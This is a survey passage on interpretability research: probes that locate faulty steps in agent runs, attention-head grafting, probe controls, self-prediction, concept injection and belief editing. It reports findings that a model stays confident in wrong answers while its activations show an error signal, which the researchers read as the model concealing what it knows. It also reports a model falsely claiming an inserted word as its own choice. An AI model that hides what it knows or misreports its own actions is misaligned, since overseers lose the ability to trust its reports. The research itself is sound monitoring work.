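A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on Who&When as follows:

1. A language model reads a failed run, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each step.
2. They label each recording 1 if the annotators blamed that step and 0 if they did not.
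3. The probe learns a weight for every number in the recording, so that faulty steps tend to get high scores.
4. On a new run, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

If a step's activations, after rescaling, are x₁, …, xₙ, its score is

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself does not change.

With Qwen 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the labelled step in 47.62% of short runs, while the best of three prompting methods on the same model found it in 14.29%. On long runs, the figures were 28.57% and 7.14%. The probe also beat the best prompt for the six other models, all smaller.

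### Grafting the information onto the answer

Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the models' answers. Their method, grafting, connects two small groups of attention heads, which are model components that each draw on particular parts of the earlier text. In the training runs, locator heads are those that most often focus on the labelled step just before the model answers. Writer heads contribute most to the step number that the model gives. On a new run, the researchers count the step each locator head focuses on most as a vote, then add a signal to the writer heads that pushes the answer towards the winning step.

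Grafting raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs to 30.16%, about twice that of the best prompt but well below the probe's. On long runs, grafting found three of the 28 labelled steps, and the best prompt found two. Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of runs.

Grafting needs no label for the new run, but the researchers used labels to choose the locator heads. The signal it adds could push the answer towards any step. Grafting's success shows that the locator heads' votes are informative, but the model may not have identified the mistake before the researchers combined those votes. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the procedure with randomly chosen heads, which would have shown how much the choice matters.

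### Does the model know, or does the probe?

The probe learned from labelled failures, but the prompts gave the model no labelled examples. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what the probe learned about Who&When's labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a probe's accuracy may reveal more about the probe than about the model.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues provide a comparison using a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained a probe on the labels from a fifth of the runs and also prompted the model in several ways.

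| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longest step | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Ask one question about the whole run | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| Prompt with error patterns from labelled runs (CORRECT) | 29.1% | 3.5% |
| Use several prompts to propose and check an answer (ErrorProbe) | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| Linear probe | 43.9% | 20.7% |

The probe did far better than asking the model a single question. ErrorProbe nearly matched the probe on short runs and did slightly better on long ones, though both of these differences are small enough to be chance. ErrorProbe did not use labelled steps, so the model could often find the mistake when prompts made it do more work. This suggests the model was able to work out the answer, which is different from already having it and leaving it out.

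Zheng and colleagues did not run another control, a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. Duan and colleagues' word-count model, trained on labelled steps, found the mistaken step in 37.5% of short runs. Zheng and colleagues' probes found it in 37% to 48%, depending on the model. They tested the probes on only 63 short runs, so even the 48% score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 36% to 60%.

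Xu and Gao compared the two kinds of classifier directly, training both on the same 1,264 runs. On natural failures, a probe on Qwen3-8B found 30.9% of the errors, while the word counter found 20.0%. The activations seem to add some information, but the test had only 55 natural failures. The probe also had access to earlier steps through the activations, while the word counter used only the current step.

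Researchers can also train a probe on meaningless labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. It gives the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on random labels.

If a probe does almost as well on random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Zheng and colleagues did not report selectivity, the difference between those two accuracies. It would have been useful because they trained a separate probe at two points in every layer of each model and don't say how they chose which one to report. If they picked the best of dozens by its score on the test runs, luck would have inflated that score.

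Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately read properties that the model didn't need for its task. A model that reads "leg A took 9 minutes" will probably represent the 9 somewhere, whether or not it uses the number to plan a route. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Zheng and colleagues did not try removing the information about the faulty step.

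The size of the models limits the conclusion too. On short runs, the probe on Qwen 7B was less accurate than the best frontier models' answers. Larger models might be better at putting what they compute into their answers, which would narrow the gap between probe and answer, but Zheng and colleagues did not probe any.

### Models reading their own runs

An agent that produced a run may have information in its activations that a model reading only the transcript lacks, such as how certain the agent was when it acted.

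*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recorded customer-service agents' activations just before each action and measured how far they were from the activations in successful runs. This measure detected failures with an AUROC of 0.787, while a comparison based on the meaning of the text scored 0.551. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

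The same measure was much worse at finding the step. On three sets of runs it was right 12% to 53% of the time, compared with 67% to 96% for always naming the last step. But most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label for such runs goes on the step where the agent gave up. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about where the agents' reasoning went wrong.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a label closer to a decisive error. They had Qwen3 models attempt hard mathematics problems, restarted each failed attempt from many points, and labeled the step after which the model almost never recovered. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they trained a probe ten times to find this step, and it never beat a rule that always guesses a point late in the solution. An average of five probes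 did beat the rule in one of two versions, so the activations may contain a weak signal. The labels are noisy because they rest on only 4 to 16 restarts from each point.

Probes can detect that a solution is wrong even when the model rates it highly. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one small model's mathematics solutions. The model was almost as confident in its wrong solutions, which it rated 4.55 out of 5, as in its right ones, which it rated 4.87. After the first step alone, a probe scored 0.79 and a word counter 0.59. The researchers interpret this as the model concealing what it knows.

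A better text classifier might narrow that difference. Subhnil and colleagues gave their classifier features such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and it scored 0.77 to 0.78 on whole solutions, close to their probe's 0.81. Yuan and colleagues' probe also gave wrong solutions higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, which partly rules out the possibility that it detects hard problems rather than mistakes.

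These results suggest that an agent's activations are more informative about whether a run is failing than about where it went wrong. If so, a developer could use the activations to choose which runs to examine, but would still need another method to find the false belief.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. The usual test compares how well two models predict the behaviour of one of them. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used something besides the training data.

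Newer tests often find no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the same models' behaviour from the same records and achieved 0.28.

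A self-report can also be accurate because of evidence that any reader of the model's output could use. In a test that *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes, a model wrote a sentence and then reported its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting. Other models that read the sentence judged the temperature just as accurately as the model that wrote it.

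*Masked by Consensus* (2026), however, found some evidence that models hold private information about whether their answers are correct. It trained classifiers to predict a model's correctness from either that model's activations or another model's. If two models tend to get the same questions right, the other model's activations can work just as well, which may hide any private information. On factual questions where the models' results differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%. A classifier used this information, so the result does not show that the model could report it.

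### Putting a concept into a model's activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests self-reports by changing the state that the model has to report. In one example, the researchers recorded a Claude model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. The difference represents the concept of capital letters. Using a technique called concept injection, they added this difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

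Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting, and almost never reported one when there was none. They noticed it before they had written anything that could have given it away. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says other details in the models' reports may be made up.

In later experiments, models were much better at noticing an injection than at naming it. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested six models that process both images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%. It named 8.7% when the researchers injected the concept without asking the model about its thoughts. An injected concept makes related words more likely, so a model can name it without noticing the injection.

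A model may not need insight into its own activations even to notice an injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that an injection can make a model more likely to answer yes. *Did I See It or Think It?* found no such effect on unrelated questions. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added cases in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations by the researchers. Four open models often reported these as injections too. They may have detected something unusual without being able to tell where it came from.

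The results also depend on whether the prompt includes accurate information about introspection. In one experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), including it raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), it lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Training helps more consistently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms.

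### From injected concepts to beliefs

When an agent explains a failure, naming the belief that caused it matters more than noticing that something is wrong. If the courier could report only that something was unusual, it would still have to choose among a, b, c, k1 and k2. A false belief also may not seem unusual to the agent that holds it. Someone who has always believed that leg A takes six minutes has no reason to notice that belief when using it.

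Singh and colleagues re-examined a test that comes closer to testing beliefs. In the original test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence against facts they knew, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the models' activations favoured the known fact and sorted the results into three groups. The models had to learn from examples to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that used only representations of words like "France" and "Rome", without the model's later processing. It was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The models could therefore have succeeded without examining their own beliefs.

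Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an agent explaining a past action. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as its own choice. Its explanation therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state that the transcript does not show, which is evidence that a model can use such a state to explain what it did. However, the explanation was false, because the researchers had chosen the word.

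### Does changing a belief change the action?

The strongest evidence that a belief caused an action would come from finding the belief in the model's activations, changing it and seeing the action change. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When the researchers changed the represented position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, so the model was using this representation.

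Researchers can also edit a language model's stored facts and reliably change its answers, as Kevin Meng and colleagues did in 2022. Error signals are harder to use in this way. Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the error signal from their model's activations, but accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points. When they copied activations from correct solutions into new attempts, one model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and blending the two sets of activations equally reduced it to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but doesn't cause them. The copying is weak evidence for that, because it damaged the model's reasoning in general.

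Most of the evidence on agents shows only that information can be read from their activations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) used probes to read a task's hidden state from the activations of small language-model agents. The probes' accuracy was 30 to 43 percentage points above chance, and they passed a selectivity check. But accuracy was about the same before the agents had trained on the task, so a readable state does not show that an agent has learned to act on it.

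None of these experiments changes a belief in an agent's activations and then reruns a task that the agent had failed. With the courier, researchers could change the time for leg A in its activations instead of its notes, and see whether its promise changes to match. They would also need to make an equally large but unrelated change to the activations, to check that the promise didn't change just because they had disturbed the model. Unlike editing an agent's notes, as Cloos and colleagues did, such an experiment could test beliefs that the agent never wrote down.
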